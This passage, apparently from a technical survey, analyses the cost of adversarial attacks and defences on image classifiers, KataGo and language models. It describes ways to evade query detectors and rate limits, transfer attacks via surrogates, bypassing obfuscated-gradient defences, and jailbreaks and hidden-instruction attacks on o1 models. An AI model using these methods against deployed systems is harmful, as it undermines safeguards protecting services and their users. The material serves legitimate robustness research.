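For RayS, making more queries in total is worthwhile because it cuts the number flagged by more than half. On ImageNet, searching in small steps and stopping early where an exact distance wasn't needed reduced flagged queries from 244 to 103, while unflagged ones rose from 84 to about 290. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried both versions on a commercial detector of unsuitable pictures, using 200 images. The original needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged.

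The changes to these pictures were noticeable, at around 32 brightness levels. Commercial services accept ordinary image files, which store brightness in whole levels, so the attack couldn't detect improvements smaller than one level. Research code usually works with much finer steps, so its query counts may be too low for real services.

From the published rules of large platforms, the researchers estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one, though they call this an educated guess. Meta, for example, restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If an attacker abandons each account after seven violations, the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the modified one 12.

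Under the root-of-squares measure, the modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged ones from 800 to around 1.1 million. That is roughly 3,300 extra queries for each flagged query avoided, so whether the change is worthwhile depends heavily on where in the estimated range the true cost of a flagged query lies. At one query per second, the change also lengthens the attack from half an hour to 13 days.

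An attacker may be able to avoid the higher cost. Companies that sell picture-checking services expect customers to send unsuitable pictures, and the detector in this test cost the same to use whatever the result. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker can pose as a customer of such a company, develop an adversarial picture there, and use it against any website that relies on the same model. The website would receive only the finished picture.

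### Can a service stop the queries?

A service can try to detect an attack by looking for similar queries, since attack queries are usually small variations on one picture. Blacklight, a defence from 2022, compares a short fingerprint of each query with those of earlier queries and raises an alarm when too many match. Liu and colleagues report that a randomised version of their attack evaded Blacklight entirely. This is one team's test of its own attack, but it suggests that a service shouldn't rely on similarity alone. A stricter alarm may also catch more ordinary users, because they too upload near-identical pictures, such as several shots of the same scene.

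A defender can also reveal less about the model's scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores to two decimal places, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time. A tiny change to the picture often leaves the rounded scores unchanged. However, they hadn't adapted the attacks to the rounding, and they note that it also gives legitimate users less information. Hiding the scores completely was a strong obstacle in 2018, when it raised the median for attacks aiming at a chosen class to 2.8 million queries. It is now a weak obstacle to an attacker who will accept any wrong class, because that attack may need only a few dozen labels.

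Rate limits have a similar weakness. A limit of one query per minute would stretch the 39-query attack to 39 minutes, which would deter few attackers, but a business checking 100,000 pictures would need over two months. Limits are more useful against targeted attacks and searches for very small changes, which take thousands of queries. Even then, the attacker can open more accounts, though this adds the price of the accounts to that of the queries.

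None of these measures affects an attacker who prepares the adversarial input on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished result.

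## Can one costly preparation serve many attacks?

An attacker who works on a surrogate can do most of the computing before choosing an input to alter, then use the same surrogate again for the next input. How much this saves depends on the number of inputs. If *P* is the one-off cost, *n* is the number of inputs and *c* is the additional cost of each one, then

cost per input = *P*/*n* + *c*

Take an invented example. Preparation takes 100 GPU-hours, after which each adversarial input takes one second. A rival method needs no preparation but searches for ten minutes per input. With only one input to alter, the prepared attack takes 100 hours instead of ten minutes. With 100 inputs, it still averages about an hour each. The two methods draw level at

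*n* = 360,000 / (600 − 1) ≈ 601 inputs

where 360,000 is the preparation time in seconds. At 10,000 inputs, the prepared attack averages 37 seconds each.

This assumes that both methods always succeed, but prepared attacks often have a lower success rate than the search. If the prepared attack worked on only half its inputs, the attacker would need to try it on about 1,200 inputs before it took less time per success than the search. The same formula works when *P* and *c* are measured in queries or money.

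### Surrogates and why attacks transfer

An attacker does the least computing when somebody else has already trained the surrogate. Many image classifiers are free to download, so an attacker whose target does an ordinary job, such as naming everyday objects, may need almost no computing for the one-off preparation. Otherwise, the attacker can train a surrogate on similar data or on the target's answers to queries. Either way, the attacker can compute gradients on the surrogate.

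An input made for one model often fools another because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's. A change that raises the surrogate's error therefore tends to raise the target's too.

The surrogate's and target's decision boundaries don't match exactly, so a change that only just fools the surrogate may fail on the target. A looser perturbation limit lets the attacker push the input further past the surrogate's boundary. In one test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, 22% of the adversarial inputs transferred at a limit of 0.25 and 85% at a limit of 0.5.

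### Learning from the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only labels and has very little data. Their method trains a surrogate in rounds:

1. Collect a few examples, such as ten handwritten versions of each digit.
2. Query the target for a label for each example.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled examples.
4. Make a slightly altered copy of each example, using the surrogate's gradient to choose the direction in which its score for that label changes fastest. Add the copies to the collection and go back to step 2.

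The copies direct the queries towards inputs where the model's answer is likely to change. When the researchers queried pictures of random noise instead, the surrogate didn't learn the task.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 examples become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, the attacker can copy only a random selection of the examples in later rounds. If the attacker copies 400 examples in each round after the third, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

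Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, a company that offered automated training of classifiers. They made 10,000 adversarial inputs for each surrogate, with a single gradient step per input:

| Host of the target | Type of surrogate | Queries to train it | Inputs the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 9,600 | 84% |
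| Amazon | Logistic regression, a much simpler model | 800 | 96% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 89% |

The MetaMind query count comes from doubling the 150 starting examples six times.

On Amazon, 800 queries were enough to produce about 9,600 successful inputs, or one query for every 12 successes. At one query per second, the preparation would take about 13 minutes. Searching for each input separately would take at least one query per input, and usually many more.

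These were easy targets, however. The researchers had trained all three models themselves, through their own accounts, to recognise handwritten digits, so none was a product that the host company sold. The limit on the change to each pixel was 0.3, about 77 of 255 brightness levels, which leaves a digit readable but is far looser than the limits in most tests on photographs. Amazon's model also turned out to be a logistic regression, which Papernot and colleagues considered especially easy to fool.

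More preparation didn't always help much. Going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised the success rate on Google from 84.5% to 97% when the surrogate was a neural network. On Amazon, with a logistic regression surrogate, the same increase raised the success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate. The one behind the 84% result on MetaMind labelled 81% of ordinary digits correctly. Another, which started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, labelled only 67% correctly, but 79% of its adversarial inputs still fooled the target. Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the surrogate's design matters little, though their results are less clear on this. In one test, transfer ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs, and the best result came from an exact copy of the target's design.

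Preparation can take far more queries for harder tasks. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) write that training a surrogate this way fails for complex image classification. They cite a more recent method that needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model, which would take at least 46 days at one query per second.

Whether such a copy is worthwhile depends on the attack it would replace. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack needed a median of 39 queries, so 4 million queries would be enough for about 100,000 such attacks. Ilyas and colleagues needed 11,650 queries to reach a chosen class, so the copy would take fewer queries than their attack after about 340 inputs, if every input transferred. Both attacks were on larger ImageNet pictures, and copying an ImageNet model would probably take more queries, so these estimates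 of how many attacks would justify a copy are likely too low.

### Choosing the wrong class

Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to move the picture out of the correct class's region, and the two models roughly agree on where that region ends. A targeted attack must also move the picture into one particular class's region, and the models may agree much less on where that region is.

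The MetaMind results show that an untargeted attack gives little control over the new label, so it doesn't help an attacker who needs a 3 to be classified as a 1. At a limit of 0.25, the target classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. As the limit increased, it classified most altered digits as either 4s or 8s, whatever the original digit was.

Suya and colleagues tested targeted transfer on 100 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. They used four downloadable classifiers together as surrogates, since a change that fools several models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. One attack produced the chosen class on fewer than 20% of the pictures after the usual 40 steps, but on nearly 80% with more steps.

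That success rate is probably higher than a real attacker should expect. The target was DenseNet-201, and one of the surrogates was DenseNet-121, a smaller network of the same design. Each of the other ordinary targets was also closely related to one of the surrogates. All these designs date from 2014 to 2017, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to current commercial models.

### When more computing stops helping

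Extra steps in a white-box attack can waste time but can't make the result worse, because the attacker can keep the best result so far. The attacker can't do this in a transfer attack, because they can't see which result works best on the target.

In Suya and colleagues' tests, the altered pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but few of them fooled the target by then. An attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the later successes. In the targeted test on DenseNet-201, however, success on the target levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, even though the attack kept reducing the error on the surrogates.

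Extra steps could also make an attack less successful. Against an adversarially trained target, an untargeted attack was most successful after about ten steps, although the surrogates' error kept rising until the end of the run.

A likely explanation is that the early steps exploit weaknesses the models share, while later steps increasingly exploit weaknesses that only the surrogates have. The surrogates' gradients contain no information about where the target differs from them, so extra steps cannot correct for those differences. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a similar early limit when they transferred text attacks between language models. An attacker with spare computing may do better to add more varied surrogates, which also needs to be done only once.

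A few queries can provide the missing information. Suya and colleagues first made adversarial inputs on four surrogates and sent them to the target, then ran a score-based query attack only on the pictures that failed to transfer. This took an average of 117 queries per picture, compared with 2,317 for the query attack alone. Both methods succeeded on every picture. At one query per second, the average wait falls from 39 minutes to two minutes.

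### How local running time changes the ranking

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues therefore gave each attack 30 minutes for a batch of five pictures on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, the same gaming card that Carlini and Wagner used. That averages six minutes per picture, much longer than most white-box attacks need.

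All the attacks compared are versions of the repeated-step method. SMI-FGSM smooths the gradient by combining information from different parts of the picture. After 100 steps, it was slightly ahead of a rival called MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, so given equal time it could take about twice as many steps, and it came out ahead. MIDI-FGSM was also the attack that rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it did so in less time than another rival, Admix-FGSM, took to complete 40 steps.

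The ranking of query attacks also depended on whether researchers limited queries or measured time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, RayS and BayesOpt, on an ImageNet classifier. RayS searches by flipping signs in blocks of the picture, while BayesOpt fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both attacks had few queries. But RayS was well ahead when the researchers measured time on the attacker's own machine, because fitting BayesOpt's model takes more and more computing as the answers accumulate.

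RayS would therefore suit an attacker who can query the model freely, for example because it runs on their own device in protected hardware that hides its parameters.

### One change for many pictures

A surrogate saves queries, but the attacker still has to run a separate search for each picture. A universal change removes that search as well, because it is a single pattern *δ* that makes the model misclassify most pictures when added to them.

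To find one, the attacker can repeat the usual gradient step but combine the gradients of many training pictures:

*δ* ← clip(*δ* + *α* · sign(Σ ∇*L*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*)))

Each step changes the pattern in the direction that raises the combined error over all the pictures. Once the pattern is ready, altering another picture takes only one addition per pixel value. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what that picture will be.

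The disadvantage is that one pattern has to work for very different pictures. Under the same limit, the best change for a particular picture is always at least as good as the best universal one, so a universal change will usually fail more often or need a looser limit.

Suya and colleagues' survey includes methods that compute a universal change from a surrogate alone, without any of the target's training pictures. It also includes a method that improves such a change using only the target's labels.

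### A network that produces the changes

An attacker can also train a second network to generate a different change for each picture. During training, this generating network outputs a change for a picture, and the attacker adds that change to the picture and runs the surrogate on the result. The attacker then passes the gradient back through the surrogate and uses it to adjust the generating network's parameters so that its next changes raise the surrogate's error more. After training, attacking a new picture takes one forward pass through the generating network.

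If the generating network is about as large as the surrogate, running it once takes about 1/300 as much computing as a 100-step attack, because each step of that attack takes about as much computing as three forward passes.

Targeted attacks need more preparation. Some methods in the survey train a separate network for each target class, which could mean a thousand networks for ImageNet. Others train one network that takes the chosen class as an additional input. The attacker can also train the network on surrogate models first, then improve it with queries to the target model.

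A rough calculation shows when these methods save computing. It uses the earlier example of ResNet-18 and tiny pictures, in which a gradient step takes 3.6 milliseconds and a 100-step attack takes 0.36 seconds. Suppose that a universal change takes 100,000 gradient steps to find, or six minutes. Suppose also that a generating network of the same size as ResNet-18 trains on 500,000 pictures, with a forward and a backward pass through both networks each time. This takes an hour. The average times per picture are then:

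| Number of pictures | Separate 100-step attacks | Universal change | Generating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 100 | 0.36 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| 1 million | 0.36 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

Under these assumptions, the universal change starts to save time after 1,000 pictures, and the generating network after about 10,000. Both would start to save time after fewer pictures if attacking each picture separately took minutes, as it did in the transfer attacks on ImageNet.

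### Training an opponent for a Go program

The adversaries that beat KataGo needed far more preparation than any of these attacks because they had to choose a good move in whatever position the opponent created, often more than a hundred times per game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a small network, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't compute gradients through it. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

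Training the first adversary took 12 GPU-days on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card, or roughly two weeks on a single card that anyone could buy. That is equivalent to 20.4 GPU-days on the V100, a slower data-centre card from 2017. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule against early passing.

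Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the modified program. This took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which is six years on one card or about three weeks on a hundred. Croce and colleagues' slowest attack took 18 minutes per picture, so the training took nearly 180,000 times as long, although the cards differed. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move, at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players.

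Much less training would have been enough for most of those wins. Against the modified KataGo, which also examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary won 65% of games after 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 96% after the full 2,223. The last thousand GPU-days may have helped more against opponents that search further, because that part of the training included games against a KataGo that examined up to 131,072 positions per move.

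Most of the computing went into generating the training games, and in the later stages each game took a great deal of computing because of KataGo's own search. The adversary therefore used 14% as much computing as KataGo's training but played less than 2% as many games. The 14% is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues had only a minimum estimate of KataGo's training, 15,881 GPU-days. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%.

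Once trained, the adversary can play any number of games. Its training comes to 2.2 GPU-days per game when spread over 1,000 games, and about three GPU-minutes per game over a million. However, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

A human could reuse the strategy more successfully than the network could. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The same player also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the strategy against several more programs with no additional computing.

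### Retraining an old adversary

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training, which made the original adversary almost useless against newer versions. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, continued training existing adversaries against the new opponents rather than having to start from scratch. In the table, the additional computing is the total for each adversary minus the total for the one it started from.

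| Opponent | Starting point | Additional V100 GPU-days | Positions the opponent examined per move | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 2022 adversary | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| New program with a different type of network | 2022 adversary | 409 | 65,536 | 78% |

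Retraining each adversary took much less computing than training the original, though the adversaries that faced newer versions of KataGo won less often. Retraining against the May 2024 version took about a quarter as much computing as retraining against the December 2023 version, and the resulting adversary won more games, even though its opponent had trained longer against such attacks. The training schedule may explain some of the difference, because the two runs differed in how gradually they raised the opponent's strength.

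Training that starts from a finished adversary is also likely to find another version of the same trick. To look for different weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started from an early stage of the 2022 adversary, which had trained for only 164 GPU-days and didn't yet use the ring attack. After another 1,701 GPU-days, the adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which examined 512 positions per move. It had found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture.

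## How far do defences raise the attacker's cost?

After KataGo's developer trained the program on the ring attack, attackers needed hundreds more GPU-days to start winning again. For most defences, the increase in computing is harder to measure because it depends on what the defence does to the adversarial inputs. It may remove them, so that no change within the perturbation limit fools the model on a given picture. It may make them harder to find, so the attacker needs more steps, restarts or queries. Or it may leave them all in place and only spoil the gradient, which stops the usual attack program from finding them.

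If a model still classifies a picture correctly after an attacker runs 100 gradient steps, the defence may have made adversarial inputs harder to find, removed them, or only spoiled the gradient that the attack follows. On ResNet-18, 100 steps take 0.36 seconds, so a defence that makes adversarial inputs ten times harder to find raises the time to 3.6 seconds. If the defence has removed them, no amount of time is enough. If it has only spoiled the gradient, the usual attack may fail for weeks until someone corrects the program, after which it takes about a third of a second again.

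### Spoiled gradients

A defence might round every pixel value to one of eight brightness levels before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, so a pixel with zero gradient doesn't move. If the attack starts from the original picture, it could run for a week without changing any pixel.

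The model may still be easy to fool if the attacker knows which pixels to change. The eight levels are about 36 apart, so a change of 8 can push roughly one pixel in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels then changes by that much after rounding.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and showed how to get round it. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the model's answer but skips it when computing the gradient. This approximate gradient often points in a useful direction, and each step takes no more computing than before. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise. With 30 draws per step, the attack on ResNet-18 takes about 11 seconds.

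An adaptive attack is one designed for the defence it faces. Its running time doesn't include the time spent finding out what the defence does, which was an hour or two in the case Carlini described. The attack may also need more computing. The one that Pang and colleagues adapted to evade a detector took almost 12 minutes per picture, but that would not stop many attackers.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists defences that researchers broke between 2016 and 2022, often with small adjustments to existing attacks. One of them, MagNet, relied on a model of what genuine pictures look like. Carlini and Wagner broke it by searching for pictures that the classifier got wrong and MagNet accepted as genuine. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had broken twelve recent defences for language models.

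*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and Vaishnavi, 2024) partly blames this record on the research community's assumptions. Researchers commonly let the attacker bypass any defence that isn't built into the model, so a new defence has to be almost perfect to count as a success. This objection is stronger for a model behind an online service, where query limits and account bans also hinder the attacker, than for one that anybody can download.

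### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove adversarial inputs by training the model on them. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct class of picture *x*, and *L* for the model's error. The aim is

minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over *δ* within the limit of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, which looks for the change that does the most damage to the current model. The minimisation outside is ordinary training, except that it lowers the error on the attacked pictures. In practice the two alternate:

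1. Take a batch of training pictures and attack each one, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent.
2. Adjust the parameters to lower the error on the altered pictures, keeping their correct labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the model as it now is.

Ordinary training takes one gradient step per picture in each round. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven, so it needs about eleven times as much computing. Using fewer attack steps saves computing, but a weak attack can miss changes that a stronger attack would later find.

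AdvXL, a 2024 project that scaled up both the model and its training data, produced one of the better results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, describes AdvXL's best model, which has about a billion parameters and trained on about 5 billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% after AutoAttack had changed each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels.

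AutoAttack therefore fooled the AdvXL model on about 15% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. An attacker who doesn't care which picture works would need to try about 6.5 on average, so the defence multiplies that attacker's computing by the same factor, plus any extra computing a stronger attack needs per picture. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work has a 15% chance with AutoAttack and otherwise may never succeed, which an average time per success doesn't show.

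The protection is also narrow because, as Zaremba and colleagues point out, the defender has to know in advance what kinds of change an attacker might make. A model trained against changes of 4 brightness levels may fail at 16, or if the attacker rotates the picture. They compare training language models against known jailbreaks to "whack-a-mole", since attackers keep finding new ones. For the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker's computing also rose more slowly than the defender's.

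*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. It cites earlier work which found that scaling up existing forms of adversarial training is highly inefficient.

### When no search can succeed

If no change within the limit fools the model on a particular picture, every attack on that picture fails, however long it runs. Reporting that running time as the time an attack needs would be a mistake, because the search ended only when the attacker gave up.

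Certified robustness comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit will fool the model, which a failed search for such a change can't provide. Exact proofs are slow to compute for large networks, but randomized smoothing gives weaker guarantees much faster. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and answers with the class that gets the most votes.

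The vote is stable because moving a picture a short distance hardly changes the collection of noisy copies. Most copies of the altered picture could equally have come from the original, so the attacker can shift only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 how far the guarantee extends. In its simplest form it is

certified distance = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the winning class's share of the votes, which must be above one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the root-of-squares measure.

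With *σ* = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32, if 90% of the noisy copies get the same label. No attack can change the vote at a limit of 0.1, the tighter of the two limits compared earlier for Croce and colleagues' attacks, but one might succeed at their looser limit of 0.4. If 99% of the copies get the same label, the certified distance rises to 0.58, and no attack can succeed at either limit.

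The certificate also takes computing, because the defender has to estimate *p* by sampling. The estimate leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, and reducing that chance takes more copies. Classifying 10,000 copies with ResNet-18 takes 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 12 seconds at the speed assumed for a single picture. That is more than 30 times the computing of a 100-step attack, although a GPU could process the copies together much faster because they don't depend on each other. A larger *σ* can extend the guaranteed distance, but it can also lower the model's accuracy because noise makes pictures harder to classify.

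Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is usually more dangerous than confusing two breeds of dog. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts the certificate to a table of how harmful each mistake is, so that the defender can concentrate on ruling out the most harmful ones.

### Seconds for the attacker, hours for the defender

A common argument for the attacker's advantage compares running times. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, write that training takes hours or days, while finding a successful adversarial input takes seconds. They calculate the cost to each side in the same way:

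training cost = price of hardware per hour × hours per training picture × number of training pictures

attack cost = price of hardware per hour × hours per attacked picture × number of attacked pictures

The ResNet-18 example gives a rough test of the claim. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Assume that training goes through all of them 100 times, at 3.6 milliseconds per gradient step, on a card that rents for $1.39 per hour.

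| Task | Gradient steps | Time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on one picture | 100 | 0.36 seconds | 0.01 cents |
| Ordinary training | 5 million | 5 hours | $7 |
| Adversarial training with a ten-step attack | 55 million | 55 hours | $76 |

Ordinary training takes 50,000 times as much work as the attack, and adversarial training takes 550,000 times as much. Processing pictures in large batches on the graphics card would make training much faster in practice, but it would also speed up an attack on many pictures.

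With language models, training and attack both take longer, but the ratio between them is similar. Training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the amount used to train Pythia, takes about 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed assumed for text, that is more than eight years on one card, or about 80,000 times the 55 minutes a 500-step GCG search takes.

Go is an exception, since training the ring-attack adversary took about a tenth as much computing as training KataGo. It is fair to say that white-box attacks on small image classifiers take seconds, but not every kind of attack is that fast.

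Meyers and colleagues turned the comparison into a score:

score = training time per training picture ÷ expected time until an attack succeeds

One study estimated the expected attack time with survival analysis, the statistics engineers use to predict when a part will fail. A score well above 1 means that attacking the model takes less computing than training it, and the study classes such a model as broken.

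The score compares the attack time with the training time per picture, not with the total training time. In the example, 5 hours of training on 50,000 pictures comes to 0.36 seconds per picture, the same as the attack time. The score is therefore 1, even though the whole training run took 50,000 times as long as the attack. A ten-step attack that always succeeded would raise the score to 10. Adversarial training multiplies the training time by 11, so it lowers the score unless attacks take at least 11 times as long to succeed.

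One study tested ResNet classifiers with between 18 and 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using one V100 card, six attacks and four simple defences. The defences added noise to the training pictures, added noise when the model answered, rejected uncertain answers, or stored pixel values less precisely. None consistently did better than having no defence. Attacks took slightly longer to succeed against networks with more layers, but mostly because those networks took longer to answer, which slows every step of an attack without making the model any harder to fool.

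The researchers left out adversarial training because it takes so long, so their results don't cover the best-known way of removing adversarial inputs. They argue that even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would lower the score only about a hundredfold, and they consider 99% optimistic based on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models. This argument holds if the attacker can keep trying new pictures until one succeeds. If the attacker needs a particular picture and the defence has made that one robust, trying for a hundred times as long won't help.

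The published version of the study, reprinted in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), contradicts itself. In one passage every ResNet meets the score's minimum requirement, and in another every ResNet fails it. The earlier version is clearer, and in it every configuration does very badly against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

The thesis also includes a test of retraining on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that trains much faster. Meyers and two co-authors repeatedly attacked the classifiers, added the altered inputs to the training data and retrained. They still found a strong attack within milliseconds. This is weak evidence against adversarial training as described above, because they labelled every altered input "malicious" instead of keeping its correct label. That blurs the boundary between the two classes,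 and the error on ordinary inputs rose to roughly 50%.

Better hardware doesn't obviously favour the defender. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) found in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* that newer GPUs shortened training, but that the extra money and electricity far outweighed the small gains in accuracy. Attackers can rent the same faster GPUs to produce more adversarial inputs per hour.

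### Hard in theory, easy in practice

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size, gives another reason to expect attackers to have the advantage. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one might take very long. Attacking a classifier is this kind of problem, because checking a proposed adversarial input takes a single forward pass.

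Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial input exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. Their proof covers ReLU networks, which consist of additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(*x*, 0). Such a network can do logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", then

*a* and *b* = max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0)

*a* or *b* = 1 − max(1 − *a* − *b*, 0)

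not *a* = 1 − *a*

Someone could build a network that changes its answer only when 100 yes-or-no inputs satisfy a long list of conditions. To find an adversarial input, an attacker would then have to find a combination that meets every condition. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Better methods solve many such problems quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them.

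Training a robust classifier is harder still. The attacker has to determine whether any allowed change makes the answer wrong, while the defender has to determine whether any parameters keep the answer right under every allowed change. Checking even one set of parameters means showing that no adversarial input exists, which is as hard as the attacker's whole problem. Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, even if the model only has to be robust on one input. Σ₂ᴾ contains NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems, though nobody has proved this.

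These are worst-case results, so although the attack problem is NP-complete, a particular network may take only a second to attack. Marro and Lombardi's proofs use networks built to contain difficult puzzles, whether or not training is likely to produce such networks. Networks in use are trained by gradient descent, which works because the effects of small changes show which way to adjust the weights. An attacker can often use the same kind of information to adjust the input. The attacker also rarely needs the best possible change, and can often move on to another picture if one is difficult.

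Their own measurements show that practice can be far from the worst case. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, they computed the smallest successful change exactly. The best change found by seven ordinary attacks was on average only 2% to 5% larger.

Marro and Lombardi think the gap between the two classes helps explain why researchers keep breaking defences. They note that problems with the defender's "there is ... for every" structure are usually much harder in practice than those with the attacker's "there is" structure. This is plausible, but if the attacker's problem is hard in theory and usually easy in practice, the defender's might also be easier than its class suggests. They also list simpler advantages that may matter just as much. The attacker can study the model first and work on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without giving up much accuracy.

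They also show that the theoretical advantage can shift to the defender if the defence runs when an input arrives. Their proposed defence, Counter-Attack, attacks each incoming input to see whether a change within a set distance would alter the model's answer. With an exact attack, running this defence is NP-hard, while getting past it with a larger change is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The defender then has to run an attack on every input, including harmless ones. Even an ordinary 100-step attack, which gives only a partial guarantee, takes about 300 times as much computing as classifying the picture.

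### More computing for each answer

Language models can also use more computing on each input. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether the extra computing protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks in the study.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack used many example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. With more reasoning, instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings.

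Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them at the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

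The highest reasoning level doubled the attackers' work compared with the lowest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. The study gives the levels only as settings, so the table doesn't show how much extra computing the defender needed for that doubling. The defender also has to run the extra reasoning on every request, including those from ordinary users.

Several attacks kept working:

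- When the rules were ambiguous, more reasoning hardly helped. An attacking program could reword a harmful request as a general question about, say, online privacy, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's own rules, since answering the reworded question may not break them.
- An attacker with white-box access can replace words with arbitrary lists of numbers that no typed text could produce. With no limit on their size, these soon succeeded almost every time. With a limit, more reasoning helped, but enough of them still worked.
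- A prompt could persuade the model to reason less. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.
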